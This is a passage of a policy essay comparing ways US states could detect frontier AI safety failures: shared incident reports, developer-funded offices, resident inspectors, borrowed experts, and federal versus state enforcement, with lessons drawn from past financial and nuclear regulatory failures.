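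Early in 2012, one of these examinations found possible violations at Ocwen, which collected mortgage payments. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and 49 states later accused Ocwen of charging unauthorised fees and misleading borrowers, among other things. In December 2013 the company agreed to reduce borrowers' debts by $2 billion. The case shows that state examiners can jointly uncover misconduct at a national company, but it is only one case, and people remember it because the examination worked.

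New York could soon start sharing critical safety incident reports, since its new office may send them to other government bodies at its discretion (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026), Narayan proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share them securely. He stresses that some of the most serious risks may come from models that a developer runs only internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than its public products.

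California's authority to share incident reports with other states is less clear. SB 53 lets Cal OES pass them to "appropriate state agencies", which a cautious lawyer might read as only California agencies. Any state that receives another's reports would also need a legal basis for keeping them secret, or a developer's competitors might obtain them with a public-records request.

Joint examinations would take longer to arrange because none of the three AI laws lets officials enter a developer's offices. Insurance and mortgage regulators can share an examination because each has the power to conduct one. Coalitions of attorneys general can already share subpoenas and experts, but they usually do so only after they have found something to investigate.

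Sharing reports would save staff time and cost little, but it could spread one state's mistakes. If Cal OES wrongly judged that an event fell below the threshold and other states relied on that decision, they would all miss the same failure. In the weakest-link example, this would move the state towards complete overlap. States could share reports but still assess them separately.

### An office that developers pay for

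California's SB 69 seems to have failed because it would have cost $7 million a year, and fees on developers would remove much of that obstacle. In New York, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers pay proportional shares of what the Department of Financial Services spends to administer the RAISE Act. Illinois will charge its developers similarly.

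The cost to developers would be small. If five of them split $7 million equally, each would pay $1.4 million. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 18 minutes. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, it would be nearly 0.3% of revenue, so basing the fee on revenue would be fairer.

Critics worry that a regulator will go easy on the companies that pay for it. One example is the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that supervised savings banks and depended on their fees. Washington Mutual, the largest of these banks, supplied between 12% and 15% of the agency's revenue, according to a Senate investigation published in 2011. Examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, yet the agency did little to make it fix them. The bank collapsed in September 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency.

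An AI office with five equal payers would get 20% of its money from each, so it would depend on each of them even more. But a savings bank that disliked its regulator could switch to another by changing its legal status, and take its fees with it. The mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. A large AI developer can't choose its regulator in New York and would escape the fee only by leaving the state's market or falling below the thresholds. As long as the law sets the fee and officials can't waive it, the office has little financial reason to please a developer.

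Fees also don't guarantee that the office will hire the right people. A state that pays ordinary government salaries may have the money for 28 positions and still struggle to fill the few that involve testing models.

### Inspectors who stay at the company

Most of the designs above depend on someone sending a report. A resident inspector can notice a failure that nobody has reported and ask about it while the people involved still remember it. Of the six designs, this one comes closest to addressing unreported failures, which regulators know least about.

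In a September order, Newsom asked for proposals to place an independent verification organisation inside each frontier developer's laboratory. Under the November recommendations, the state would license these organisations and could revoke their licences. UA.News reports that they would need enough access to test the models continually and would give the state their unredacted findings. Illinois, by contrast, will get only a redacted copy.

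These evaluators would still work for private bodies, unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers so that the developers keep working with them. CalMatters reports that the recommendations ask the state to consider assigning the evaluators itself. The Gujarat experiment supports that idea.

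Stationing two state inspectors at each of five developers would take ten people. California's justice department has estimated $250,000 per position for other work, and at that rate the inspectors would cost $2.5 million a year. The cost could be higher, because developers pay good AI researchers far more than $250,000.

There is little direct evidence on how much resident inspectors catch. Bizet found that local monitoring made French nuclear operators follow reporting guidelines more closely, which is encouraging because better reporting would help every other part of the system. But inspectors on site can still miss a lot, as happened at one American plant.

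In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water there, and it was not designed to do so. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant.

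GAO's 2004 review found that the inspectors knew about boric acid deposits on the vessel's lid and about air monitors that kept clogging. They did not realise what these warning signs could mean, so they did not fully pass them on to colleagues elsewhere in the commission, some of whom might have understood. The commission also regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. The plant's owner had also given the commission inaccurate information.

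An inspector at an AI developer could make the same mistake. If a monitoring alert kept failing during tests, staff might call it a software bug, and an inspector without specialist training could easily accept that. After a year of friendly explanations, even a good inspector may stop asking. Rotating inspectors helps keep them from becoming too trusting of staff. Regular contact with specialists outside the company would help make up for their lack of expertise, especially if inspectors had to report unexplained oddities as well as violations.

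### Borrowed specialists

Few states can afford a permanent expert in every technical subject that an AI investigation might involve, but they could share experts with federal agencies and universities. This would mainly help after a report arrives, because states would miss fewer failures for lack of someone who can judge whether the report is credible or design a test to check it.

Some of the legal authority needed already exists. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies exchange staff with states and universities, normally for up to two years. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has tested advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. A state examiner who spent a year there would return with skills that few state offices have. University researchers could also repeat a disputed test for the state, much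 as California's laboratory did with the Volkswagens.

Researchers would need computing power for this. According to CalMatters, the November recommendations would fund CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors. The surcharge may raise less money than expected. As a hypothetical example, a 10% surcharge on $20 million of annual audit fees would raise $2 million a year.

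Borrowed experts may have conflicts of interest. Universities accept research money and computing credits from AI companies, and specialists move easily between jobs. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* reports that one of its contributors now works at Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. People who understand frontier AI have few places to work, so a state that refused help from anyone with industry ties would have hardly anyone left to ask. The state could instead require experts to disclose those ties and keep them off cases involving recent or likely employers.

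The White House can end a state's arrangement with federal testers, so a state that relied entirely on them could lose them during a dispute over its AI law.

### What the Carnegie Endowment and AEI recommend

Two think tanks published long assessments of the state laws shortly before California released its plan. Both support making developers disclose more, but for different reasons.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Such a law holds developers to their safety commitments without fixing the technical details in statute, where a safety test specified in 2026 might be useless by 2028.

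Ziosi and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a state that acts too early may lock in bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. They see disclosure as a way to gather evidence for later decisions. Besides stronger evaluation and fuller incident reports, they want California to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems fully automate the research that produces their successors.

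The two positions require a regulator to have different staff and information. If disclosure mainly holds companies to their promises, the office needs lawyers who can compare a published framework with what the company did. If disclosure is supposed to produce evidence about danger, the office also needs detailed reports of events, including events that break no promise, and people who can check those reports. The Carnegie approach is more convincing on detection, because a company's promises can't reveal a failure that the company hasn't noticed.

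California's November plan goes further than either argument alone would take it. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Bailey's point about speed is a serious objection to detailed standards, but a much weaker one to an inspector or a better tip log, since neither requires the state to predict which tests will matter.

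### One federal regulator or several states

Some critics think states should not build these systems at all. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing, and that a single federal law should override them. R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* adds that federal officials know more about frontier models and have the security clearances needed to weigh the trade-offs.

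The argument about expertise matters more for detection. One office with 60 specialists could employ experts on biological weapons, cybersecurity and model testing, while three offices with 20 each might all lack the same kind of expert. A federal agency can also draw on intelligence about foreign attackers. Security clearances are a smaller obstacle for states, since the Department of Homeland Security already sponsors them for some state officials. The federal government also has powers that no state has. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models.

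The same episode shows the risk of relying on the federal government. Officials lifted the restrictions within weeks, following informal negotiations, without a standing regulator or a public process. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency instead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a body like FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. FINRA's record is mixed. It regularly examined Madoff's brokerage firm without discovering his fraud, although he ran it through an advisory business that FINRA did not regulate.

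People who want to keep state regulators reply that several offices give a report more than one chance. If one regulator pursues half of all true tips, half go nowhere. If three regulators receive every tip and each independently pursues half, at least one of them will pursue 87.5%:

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 87.5%

The states have an advantage in this calculation because their three offices together have three times the staff of the single office. If the three offices had to share the staff of one, each might pursue only a sixth of the tips. Together they would then pursue about 42%, which is less than the single office would.

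The better reason for having several regulators is that they make different mistakes. A single office might always dismiss tips from competitors, or never pursue a case without an injured victim, and hiring more people with the same habits would not help. Cal OES and the attorney general responded very differently to the Hugging Face intrusion, as New York and federal regulators did to the complaints about Theranos. Regulators also face different political pressures. A president who opposes AI regulation can weaken a federal agency, while a governor may be reluctant to upset a large local employer.

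Regulators can also all fail to act on a problem if each assumes that another is handling it. A shared log of which office has taken on which report would help, as long as offices did not forget about a case just because another office had taken it on.

Much of the cost that Londono objects to comes from differences between states' rules, while the extra chances to catch a safety failure come from having several offices that can act. A single set of rules can have several enforcers. Under the federal law on children's online privacy, companies follow one national standard, and both the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue to enforce it. Congress could do the same for frontier AI, with one incident form that goes to a federal agency and to every state with an office able to understand it.

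The main federal proposals have not followed this model so far. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the June draft, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but concludes that it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes the same draft as leaving much of the patchwork in place. Both descriptions fit because the draft targets laws on AI development, which are the ones that matter for detecting failures at developers, and leaves many laws on AI use alone.

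The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had earlier suggested a middle course in which Congress starts with national security risks and revisits the division of powers as evidence accumulates. That seems sensible while no federal agency has a standing duty to collect incident reports. If Congress overrode the state reporting rules before such an agency was ready, a developer that lost control of a model in the meantime might not have to tell any government office.
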